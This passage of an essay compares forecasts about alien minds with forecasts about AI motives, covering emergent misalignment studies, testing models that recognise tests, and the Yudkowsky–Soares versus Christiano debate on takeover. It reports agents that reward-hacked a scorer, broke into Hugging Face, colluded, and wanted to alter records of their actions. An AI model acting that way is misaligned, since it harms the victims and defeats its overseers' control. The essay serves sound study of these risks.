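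Fact A is affected in a similar way. Wright and colleagues note that advanced aliens could be common in the universe even if there are none in our galaxy, because we might only have been able to evolve in an "empty" one. They suggest testing this by looking for aliens in other galaxies, where a very large civilisation's energy use would show up as waste heat in infrared light.

### A hundred AI systems

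The same reasoning applies to predictions about AI. Suppose that there are 100 powerful AI systems, and that each independently has a 1% chance of having a harmful motive. Then:

P(at least one has a harmful motive) = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Even if each of 100 independent systems is 99% likely to be harmless, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is harmful. That chance falls to 1% if the systems are all copies with the same motive.

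Suppose each of 100 systems has a 1% chance of being harmful. The average number of harmful systems is one, whether the systems are independent or copies of each other. If they are independent and any are harmful, it is usually one or two. If they are copies, there is a 99% chance that none is harmful and a 1% chance that all 100 are.

Real AI systems fall somewhere in between. A company can train a model once and run many copies, which all share the tendencies it learned. Different companies train their own models, but they use much of the same text and similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could give many models the same bad motive. If the 100 systems are 20 copies each of five independently trained models, the chance that at least one system has a harmful motive is about 5%.

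Uncertainty about a shared method has a similar effect. Suppose you think a training method is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to give each system an independent 2% chance of a harmful motive. The average chance for each system is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 has a harmful motive is about 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the method is safe and none do.

When a forecast concerns motives that systems acquire in training, one should count separately trained models, and treat them as less than fully independent if their developers used the same methods. Counting every running copy would greatly exaggerate the number of chances for something to go wrong.

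Copies can still behave differently, though, because they get different instructions and meet different situations. If all the copies share a flaw that causes harm in one task out of a million, they will almost certainly cause harm over ten million tasks. Hart's point about the changing Vegans also applies, because companies keep training new models. If each year's models have an independent 1% chance of a harmful motive, the chance that such a motive appears at least once in twenty years is about 18%.

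The same difficulty applies to forecasts about developers. Even if LeCun is right that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine without safeguards, his forecast must hold for every developer able to build one, including careless ones. Brin's principle allows for common causes, and a law or technical obstacle that stopped careless developers would be one.

### Whether the others could stop it

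In Hart's argument, one exception matters because it can spread through the Galaxy before anyone else is there to stop it. But a harmful AI would probably start out among people and other AI systems, which might notice and oppose it. Franzen relied on this when he predicted that humanity would have powerful AIs on its side.

How much this helps depends on what the harmful system is trying to do and how far ahead it is. A system trying to take over the world would have to overcome all the others, but one trying to release an engineered virus would only have to act before anyone noticed, and the others might then only be able to limit the damage. If the harmful system were far more capable than any rival, it could be in the same position as the first civilisation in the zoo hypothesis, and its motive would matter much more than anyone else's.

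If each system has a 1% chance of having a harmful motive, the chance that at least one of 100 independent systems has one is about 63%, but the others might stop it. With 100 copies, the chance is only 1%, but the copies would all share the motive, so none would oppose the others. Ignoring human opposition, the chance of harm from the copies is therefore 1%. The independent systems are safer only if the others would stop a harmful system more than about 98% of the time, since 1.6% of 63% is about 1%.

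The other systems might well do so if it were trying to take over the world with no advantage over them, but 98% is a lot to expect if it were releasing a virus. They would also be less likely to notice a problem if they had learned the same blind spots in training. Using one copy of a model to watch another gives a company little protection against a harmful motive that both copies share.

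## What can be learned about the motives of AI systems

With no aliens to study, people who forecast what aliens would do can reason only from evolution, physics and what would be useful to almost any agent. AI systems already exist, so forecasters can study them, alter them and try again. A forecast about a superintelligence still has to go beyond this evidence, but its assumptions about motives don't have to be pure guesses.

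### How alien an AI would be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the most succinct argument for worrying about AI is that very capable systems would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than us. He adds that the argument is far from airtight. People often compare AI to aliens instead, but *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) objects that humans can shape AI in ways we could never shape an alien civilisation.

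Bostrom argued in 2012 that an AI could be much less like us than an alien. An alien would presumably have evolved, so we could expect it to care about things like food, injury, predators and offspring. A social alien might also resent freeloaders or worry about its reputation. An artificial mind needn't care about any of this. He borrowed Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably didn't consider whether a giant bug would. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a very simple goal than one with human values.

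He described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want:

- If its designers are able to give it the goal they choose, we can ask what they would choose.
- If somebody makes it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives.
- If we know neither, we can still rely on instrumental convergence.

For aliens, only the third method and inferences from evolution are available. The first two methods apply loosely to today's AI systems. The large language models behind chatbots and AI agents learn to predict how text continues from vast amounts of human writing, and companies then train them further to be helpful and harmless. The developers' intentions and other people's writing therefore both affect how the system behaves, although nobody writes its goals in directly or copies a brain.

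The blog post *General artificial intelligences will be aliens* reprints a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that most AIs would probably be extremely alien. He saw no reason to expect love, hate or pride in them, because recreating such sentiments would take deliberate and expensive effort. Chatbots make that expectation look doubtful, since they learned to write convincingly about love and pride from text, without anyone designing the ability in. But a system that can describe human motives may not act on them, just as an actor can play a miser without being greedy.

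Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that people in this debate should rely much less on analogies of any kind, because they choose which ones to use selectively. Someone might compare training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when young but may maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why they didn't compare it to raising a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-treated creature could turn on its owner, but it gives no reason to think that an AI will. He expects AIs to share our concepts, because they learn from our culture, and to do jobs that people design for them. This would make them very different from beings that share no history with us.

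One critic replied that comparing AI with aliens at least doesn't create false confidence, because we can imagine aliens that are friendly, hostile or indifferent to us. People who compare future AI with today's chatbots are more likely to assume that whatever keeps chatbots safe will continue to work. Barnett answered that "alien" makes him think specifically of a film species bent on extermination. Another critic pointed out that Barnett's own description of AIs as born into our society implicitly compares them to children.

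The first critic is right that thinking about aliens ought to make people less confident, but it often hasn't. Sagan expected old civilisations to have outgrown aggression, and Yudkowsky was sure that visitors would not half-hide in giant craft. Comparisons between AI and aliens are safer when the writer names the feature they rely on. A superintelligence might resemble an advanced alien in having options we can't foresee, but we can learn nothing from this about its motives, which depend on how people train it.

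### Whether there is evidence of alien motives

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their 2025 book that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it would have been hard to predict from this that people would love ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the chapter making this case contains parables and invented dialogue but "effectively zero empirical research".

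The nearest thing to evidence of alien drives that Barnett and colleagues could find in Yudkowsky and Soares's book was a list of six kinds of incident in its online appendix. The list includes a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot that became absurdly flattering after an update, and one that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is just what we would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of human drives better, and that such behaviour is rare.

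They are right that the list doesn't favour alien drives. It doesn't clearly favour human drives either, since a system trained on human writing would tend to misbehave in human-looking ways whatever the cause. Even human motives wouldn't necessarily be safe. A reader of the EA Forum copy of the essay pointed out that one human who became superintelligent could be disastrous for everyone else through ordinary selfishness.

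The two sides also disagree about what friendly behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's assurances of friendliness are very weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it gave such assurances. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody. They say we should consider such a plot implausible unless we have specific evidence of it.

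But we trust the coworker partly because people have shared food countless times and hardly ever poisoned it. We have no such record for very capable AI. Suppose you think an AI is equally likely to have decent or alien motives. If it would behave well 99% of the time with decent motives and 90% with alien ones, seeing it behave well raises the chance of decent motives only to about 52%. If it would behave well only 20% of the time with alien motives, the chance rises to about 83%.

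The value of good behaviour as evidence depends on how likely a badly motivated system would have been to slip up. Barnett and colleagues think it would have been quite likely, because millions of people use these systems every day in situations that never appeared in training. They also say that if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory were right, we should have caught AIs plotting to kill everyone by now. That is less convincing, since a system too weak to succeed would have little reason to try. But if the theory is consistent with good behaviour from every AI too weak to win, it is very hard to test before it is too late, which is a large part of Barnett and colleagues' complaint.

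Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare training with how a person learns. Evolution can change only genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life. Developers train AI by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to all the numbers inside a network so that its outputs improve. Barnett and colleagues think this gives developers much finer control than evolution has, like the control a culture has over what a child learns. Someone who grows up among people who all consider it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree. "You do get what you train for," they conclude. Researchers can check this by training a model to do one narrow thing and seeing what else changes.

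### A result that researchers did not expect

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they gave the already trained model extra training on a specialised set of examples. The examples showed it writing code with security holes. Afterwards, the model unexpectedly gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, while models trained on matched control data did not. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

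When the result came out, some people said they would have expected it. They reasoned that a model trained to undermine its users in one area would naturally do so in others. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes a reply from Owain Evans, one of the researchers. He said that before publishing, his team had surveyed other researchers who didn't know the result and found that they had not expected it. The survey is better evidence than anybody's recollection, because people who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it.

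The finding counts against the slogan that you get what you train for, if that means you get only what you train for. But perhaps the effect was predictable and researchers were looking at the wrong thing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset. The datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

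Before fine-tuning each model on the harmful examples, the researchers measured how similar its internal representations of 822 questions were to its average representation of those examples. People had put these questions to chatbots, and a model could plausibly answer them in an evil way. After fine-tuning, another AI model scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. The further a question was from the harmful examples, the less evil the answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean the pattern had no exceptions and 0 would mean there was no pattern. For the same models without the harmful training, it was only −0.07.

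The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out noise, and reported the layer of each network with the best correlation, though they found the pattern in many other layers. The AI judge's scores also matched those of human raters only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.6. Still, someone about to fine-tune a model could use this method to estimate where problems would appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

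Both papers came out after researchers had discovered emergent misalignment. The papers' methods help predict which questions it will affect, but nobody used such a method to predict the phenomenon itself.

A popular explanation is that the fine-tuned model has taken on an evil character. This is a motive premise, and it would explain why lessons about code affect advice about life. Li and colleagues tested it in several ways:

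- They rewrote the harmful examples, turning advice into computer code or code into advice while keeping the content the same. The change of format reduced the misalignment by 52.5% on average.
- They looked for a common pattern of internal activity behind the misbehaviour. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice shared one, but the pattern in a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated.
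- When they removed the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment increased.
- They compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models that had simply been told to act evil. In the latter, evilness did not depend on how close a question was to the harmful examples.

These results are evidence against the idea that bad training always produces the same villainous character, but different training could still produce different bad characters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that two models can give misaligned answers at nearly the same overall rate while misbehaving in quite different ways, so knowing the rate doesn't tell you what a model is inclined to do.

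Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also found the effect fragile. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to make the model behave well, and it still behaved well after the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and they could corrupt the model again. They also found that the harmful training mostly affected the model's answers to innocent questions and had little effect on how it handled openly harmful requests.

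A person who had turned malicious would be unlikely to become only half as malicious because the lessons were written as computer code, or to recover faster because the good advice was longer. So the human-drives theory has trouble explaining these experiments, even if the misbehaviour looks human. To extend a motive from one situation to another, forecasters need to know which situations a model treats as similar, and they can't rely on their own sense of similarity.

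### How people judge a model from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied that sense of similarity directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, though they looked at ability, which is easier to measure than motive. They asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered another, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks, from mathematics to law.

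For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate because they saw no connection. When they did, the changes were regular enough that Vafa and colleagues could train a program to predict them. They used it to work out where people would trust particular models after a short interaction. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes were serious, people would become overconfident about the largest models, including GPT-4, and use them for questions the models got wrong.

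They give an example of how a better model can produce worse results. In it, one model can do only arithmetic, and a user who has noticed this gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable calculus. The user sees it solve a hard problem, assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three types. It gets 100 of the 300 wrong, although it can do everything the first model can and more.

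GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may have fewer gaps of this kind. But the user wrongly assumed that a model's abilities go together as a person's do, and it is easy to make the same assumption about motives. If a human assistant is patient with your questions and honest about her mistakes, you would be surprised to learn that she had broken into another company's computers, but you have less reason to be surprised when an AI system that treats you the same way does this.

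### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders an unusual chance to study motives after an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI. METR and Redwood study the risks of advanced AI. The three investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

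OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents ended up communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it, and much less by wanting to steal answers.

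The agents believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so they could have passed with the answers they already had. An observer who knew this, and knew that the agents wanted to pass, would have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop. To predict the attack, she would also have needed to know about their mistaken belief. Forecasts based on a known goal therefore also need an assumption about what the agent believes, especially when the agent isn't clever enough to be right.

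She would also have been wrong to assume that each agent cared only about its own score. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. METR thinks the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers" and believed the group's research would be widely useful. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway. LeCun's comment that they were doing exactly what people had asked is at best half right, because OpenAI had asked them to pass the test but hadn't asked them to attack anyone.

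Some people had predicted parts of this fairly well. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems. One of their examples was *reward hacking*, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended. About eight months later, hundreds of agents attacked a company in order to reward hack. There was also some support for Omohundro and Bostrom's ideas about instrumental convergence. According to a summary by Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026), some agents joined the attack to obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials, which are useful for many purposes. This support is only modest because the agents all had much the same ultimate aim, to pass a test.

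Greenblatt reports that the agents wanted to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, describes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never joined the group. But many of those had tasks they could solve or never came across the others, so we can't count them as having resisted temptation. Of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One internal OpenAI model was behind most of the activity, so the agents were mostly copies with the same tendencies, and few opposed the rest.

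METR's account of the motives depends largely on what the agents wrote, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry into these questions could take weeks or months. Until somebody carries one out, we know roughly what these agents were trying to do but not why they were willing to go so far.

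### From present systems to a superintelligence

Thorough testing before release reveals less about an AI system's motives if the system can tell that it is being tested. METR's agents thought a great deal about how the scorer would judge them, and a system that does this could behave well whenever it expects to be checked.

Let H mean that a system has a harmful disposition, and h be the chance that this shows in any one situation if the system doesn't think it is being tested. Let r be the chance that it recognises a test and behaves well for that reason. Assume that a system without the disposition always passes. After n tests with no bad behaviour:

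P(H, given n passes) = P(H) × q^n / [P(H) × q^n + 1 − P(H)], where q = 1 − h × (1 − r)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a system has a disposition that would show in one situation in a hundred, but that it would hide whenever it recognised a test. The system then passes 500 tests. If it never recognises a test, the chance that it has the disposition falls to about 0.7%. If it recognises 90% of tests, the chance is still 38%, and if it recognises 99%, the chance is 49%, so you have learned almost nothing from the tests. More capable systems will probably be better at spotting tests, which would make good results less informative just as they become more important.

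But researchers have other evidence, including a system's written reasoning. METR found agents that wanted to alter the record of their actions made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so they haven't learned to tailor it to readers. A developer that rewarded models for innocent-looking reasoning might lose this evidence. Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did, without relying on what the system writes.

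Yudkowsky and Soares think that none of this will be enough, because engineers can only test their methods on systems too weak to defeat us, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power between powerless and all-powerful. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in this middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them, as they say developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

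The Hugging Face agents were arguably in that range, since they could break into a company but couldn't stop people from finding out and investigating. Less encouragingly, METR reports that before the break-in, OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, after agents caused an outage, and paused some evaluations while it dealt with a weakness they had exploited. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were again communicating in ways it had not approved. OpenAI had dealt with one weakness, but the agents still had a reason to look for others. Correcting problems as they appear will work much better if developers can change what systems are trying to do as well as what they are able to do.

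If developers manage to instil good motives, there are reasons to expect them to last. Barnett and colleagues' comparison with upbringing suggests that values learned early and thoroughly will stay in place. Bostrom argues that agents tend to protect their goals, so a system that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring as it became more capable. An agent with bad motives would have the same reason to keep them. Bostrom also lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals because it wants to become a different kind of agent, or to become more trustworthy to others, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake.

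Rao and colleagues' experiments show that a little further training can undo good behaviour, but deliberately retraining a model on bad advice is different from making it more capable. Li and colleagues' results may be more relevant. In their experiments, harmful training had less effect on questions further from its examples. If the same is true of the training that makes models helpful and harmless, its influence would also weaken in unfamiliar situations. But companies use far more varied examples for this training than Li and colleagues did, so its influence may extend much further. Tests on present systems can't establish whether it extends far enough for a superintelligence.

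## Applying the same test to forecasts of catastrophe

Nobody can yet establish whether good training would still guide an AI system that became superintelligent, so nobody can be certain that it would treat us well. This ignorance is also a problem for people who are certain that it would kill us. If we can't predict what a superintelligence will do because it is more intelligent than we are, we can't confidently predict that it will kill us.

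This objection applies most obviously to Yudkowsky and Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The central claim of their 2025 book, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", literally everyone on Earth will die. A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* agreed, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". The forecast is conditional, so you can accept it and still expect governments to ban the technology in time for humanity to survive.

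### Easy calls

In a passage that Quirk reproduces in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some predictions are hard and others are easy. They don't know which lottery numbers you will choose or which will come up, but they strongly predict that you won't win. They couldn't say where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but they know that the ice will melt. They use their Stockfish example to make the same point. They claim to know that a superintelligence would kill us, but not how it would do so.

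But we can easily make predictions about lotteries and ice only because we know how likely the various possibilities are. If you have to pick six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 combinations, and the organisers try hard to make them all equally likely. If the draw might be rigged, you could infer much less about your chances from the number of combinations. With the ice, nearly all the possible arrangements of the molecules are liquid water, and people have watched ice melt many times.

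For a superintelligence, we would need to know how likely it is to have a goal that leaves people alive. Let t be the chance that it takes control of the world, k the chance that it then cares enough about existing people to keep them alive, and e the chance that it kills everyone if it has control and doesn't care. Ignoring other ways everyone might die:

P(everyone dies) = t × (1 − k) × e

If all three factors are equal, each must be about 98.3% for the forecast to reach 95%. That leaves less than a 2% chance that the system cares enough to spare us. If that chance were 50% and the other factors stayed the same, the forecast would fall to about 48%, which would still be a terrible risk but not an easy prediction.

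AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's one easy call as the prediction that we will lose control of superhuman AI by default. That prediction covers only the loss of control, not our deaths. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI we had lost control of would kill us if its goals had nothing to do with ours and it could achieve them better with more resources. He added that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that taking us apart would probably be easier for the AI than making everything it built safe from a future rival.

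When somebody objected that we don't kill all the cows, Soares replied that the number of horses fell dramatically after people found a replacement for them. The example gives anyone whose safety depends on being useful a good reason to worry. But tens of millions of horses are still alive, partly because people like them, so the example supports a forecast of enormous losses better than one of extinction. An AI that liked us even slightly could prevent a rival by destroying computer chip factories instead of killing us. Soares's argument therefore depends on an AI that doesn't care about us at all.

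### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares defend that assumption in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, where they write that "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target". Keeping people flourishing isn't the most efficient way to solve most problems, so in their view an AI would do it only if it wanted exactly that. They also warn that a system that behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

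To show how much a single missing value could matter, they imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the preference for novelty. It would work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this, because engineers who could get that close to human values would almost surely be able to keep the AI from acting until they had finished.

They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a slight preference for free people getting what they want, and spends a billionth of the universe's resources on it. They list ways this could go wrong:

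- The AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It might keep people apart so they can't kill each other, and let most of them ruin their lives with badly chosen wishes.
- It might hold us to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It might count nearly all living things as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals.
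- It might digitise our brains and leave us in a simulation, where the first people to master it become dictators until the stars die out.

Yudkowsky and Soares call these examples, not predictions. The examples are good reasons to doubt that a vague concern for humans would give us a good life. But in most of them, people or digital copies of them are still around. Far fewer outcomes leave people alive and well than leave them alive. A forecast that everyone will die requires even bare survival to be rare, but Yudkowsky and Soares's defence of it is mostly about whether people would flourish.

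The chance that an AI ends up with goals that are safe for us also depends on how well engineers can choose those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers might one day direct an AI towards whatever people are trying to do, without having to list every human value, but they consider this a pipe dream with present techniques, especially if companies are racing each other. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions whether the wrong goals would be so dangerous. Most possible goals are very bad for us if an agent has a zealous drive to control the universe, but commercial pressure and training might produce a weaker kind of goal-directedness. An agent that did its task and then stopped could have many strange goals without hurting anyone.

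### Whether Yudkowsky is consistent

Yudkowsky doesn't contradict himself when he professes enormous uncertainty about alien minds but is sure what both aliens and AI would do. In both cases, he says he doesn't know which of many possible minds we would face, then claims that nearly all of them would lead to the same observable result. He also assumes in both forecasts that agents with no special interest in us would take the matter and energy around them.

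A claim of this kind is sound if it covers the minds we might actually meet, weighted by how likely each is. Yudkowsky's claims about both aliens and AI have trouble meeting this test. Most of the alien minds he considered couldn't be our neighbours because of the selection effect. We can't infer anything similar about future AI from our survival, but developers also narrow the range of minds by training systems to be helpful and trying to correct or withdraw the ones that behave badly.

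Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers select for good behaviour, not good goals. That may be true, but then the question is which goals training tends to produce, and counting possible goals can't answer it. An answer requires the kind of evidence that Barnett and colleagues accused Yudkowsky and Soares's book of lacking.

The forecaster must also have searched hard for exceptions. Vinding found motives that the alien forecast had overlooked, and an AI might likewise keep people alive because it wants to study us or suspects that something more powerful is testing how it treats the weak. If such motives together raised k to even 5%, k would be about three times what a 95% forecast allows.

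In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider some of these motives. They argue that the result would probably be horrible if an AI found something like humans fascinating or valued us as historical relics. They grant that a superintelligence could value everything we need to flourish, but treat this as one outcome in an "enormous space of possibilities". A motive that nobody has thought of could also be bad for us. But Vinding's objection still puts the forecast in doubt if even a modest share of the motives they have overlooked would lead an AI to keep some people alive.

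Yudkowsky seems inconsistent about what it means to help someone. In the alien forecast, he reasoned that visitors who wanted to help Earth and didn't care about hiding would not let people die of cancer. In the AI forecast, he and Soares insist that a mind could care about us in many strange ways, few of which we would recognise as help. But aliens might also care about us in strange ways. They might want to preserve us as they found us, diseases included, as park rangers often leave sick animals alone. If caring usually takes such odd forms, the fact that people still die of cancer is little evidence that kindly aliens aren't here. If it usually takes familiar forms, an AI that cared slightly about humans would be better for us than Yudkowsky and Soares think.

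Yudkowsky's AI forecast is the weaker of the two because it needs much more evidence. His alien forecast rules out a peculiar combination of behaviours, and most aliens with odd ideas about helping us still wouldn't fly around in giant craft. His AI forecast rules out every future in which a superintelligence exists and anybody survives.

### The dispute over slight kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made the sharpest criticism of that forecast, though he also fears an AI takeover. He was replying in the comments to *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, in which Soares argued that caring about all kinds of minds is part of human values and that other intelligent beings wouldn't necessarily share it. A later post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, reprints the exchange.

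Christiano defined kindness as caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them. He took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. But humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know, and he estimated that we would spend more than a millionth. He therefore found it striking that anyone would be confident that AI will be a million times less kind.

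A trillionth of a large enough total may be a lot. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly 20 times the power humanity now uses. Leaving Earth its ordinary sunlight would take about 450 times as much, so an AI that had only one star and was willing to give us just a trillionth of its energy might move us somewhere that needed less. An AI that controlled a thousand stars like the Sun could leave Earth alone and stay within that share.

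Christiano considered the objection that humans are treating their own peculiarities as universal. He answered that any species that builds AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind to it, however kind the species itself is. The question is therefore not chosen to fit humans, as it would be if we expected AI to like art because we do. He also argued that an agent with many unrelated preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. With 1,000 independent preferences, each with a one in 500 chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 86%.

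The two sides also disagree about what to infer from the causes of human kindness. Christiano counted about ten causes in Yudkowsky's explanation, including that our ancestors had to trade favours and used empathy to predict one another. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares adds that people can often tell who really cares about them, so caring benefits the person who cares in our present society. Yudkowsky infers from such a list that kindness depended on a series of accidents, but Christiano argues that if ten different things each made us a little kinder, other minds will probably have some causes of kindness too.

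Suppose that each of ten causes is present in half of all species, independently of the others. If any one cause is enough to produce some kindness, 1,023 species in 1,024 will have some, but if all ten are needed, only one in 1,024 will. Christiano thought the causes in Yudkowsky's explanation simply added up, and he saw similar ones in AI training, since developers train systems to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind. He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped us mostly before we were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, which could remove its kindness. He thought this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage in training.

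Soares accepted part of this. He thought people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, but he doubted that an AI would do it in that way. He renamed Christiano's quality "pseudokindness" and asked whether an AI that had it would satisfy what people say they want, what their choices reveal, or what they would want if they were wiser. He also asked whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. An AI could understand these questions and still answer them differently from us.

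Soares also denied that humans are an example of what Christiano described. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we wouldn't simply give the aliens what they wanted, because we would be tempted to teach them the meaning of friendship. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures with values closer to his. Because even a tiny expense isn't worthwhile when the same money could buy something better, he expected most kinds of slight concern to end with people dead, though he wasn't sure he would put the probability above 90%.

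Christiano answered that most people trying to help a weaker species would notice if it hated their help, and try something else. He said they could avoid killing it without working out what it would want if it were perfectly wise. Soares still thought it would be easy to wreck a species by giving it power before wisdom. But he wrote that the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them. He thought the argument might support a chance of at least one in 1,000.

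Other commenters saw different problems. One loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Another asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering. The calculation with 1,000 preferences applies equally to cruelty. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about us in ways that conflict with what we want. He objected only to the idea that it would care so little that it would use us as raw material.

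Soares is right that liking a species doesn't mean giving its members what they want. His case that the species would die out is much weaker. People who keep a breed of dog for its looks may make the dogs' lives miserable, but they don't want the breed to disappear. Christiano's estimate is also rough. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and called a 50% chance of killing everyone a "much more reasonable best guess" than 95%. One intelligent species isn't much evidence for any particular figure, but anyone who chooses 95% or more has to explain why the only example we have is so misleading.

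### Random aliens and misaligned AI

In a 2022 essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Soares compared aliens with AI by estimating how good the future would be if different kinds of minds controlled our part of the universe. He described his probabilities as rough and off-the-cuff. His best category, Strong Utopia, means that at least 95% of the future's potential value is realised. According to *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future*, he gave a 100% chance of utopia if humans solve alignment. That figure is rounded, since he wrote anything below 0.5% as roughly zero.

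He expected a misaligned AI to produce a far worse future than a randomly chosen alien species would. Like Bostrom, he thought evolved aliens would probably have more in common with us than the AI would, though he found it plausible both that they would share a lot with us and that they would share almost nothing. He put the chance that many advanced species are conscious at between one in four and one in three, and the chance that his thinking on this contained huge mistakes at about one in four. He guessed that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friendly.

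He also made a wild guess that a third of advanced civilisations accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If humans could somehow never build superintelligence, he thought there was a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us and a 30% chance that an alien-built AI would. He gave roughly no chance in any scenario to Strong Dystopia, a future in which something actively makes the world as bad as possible by human standards.

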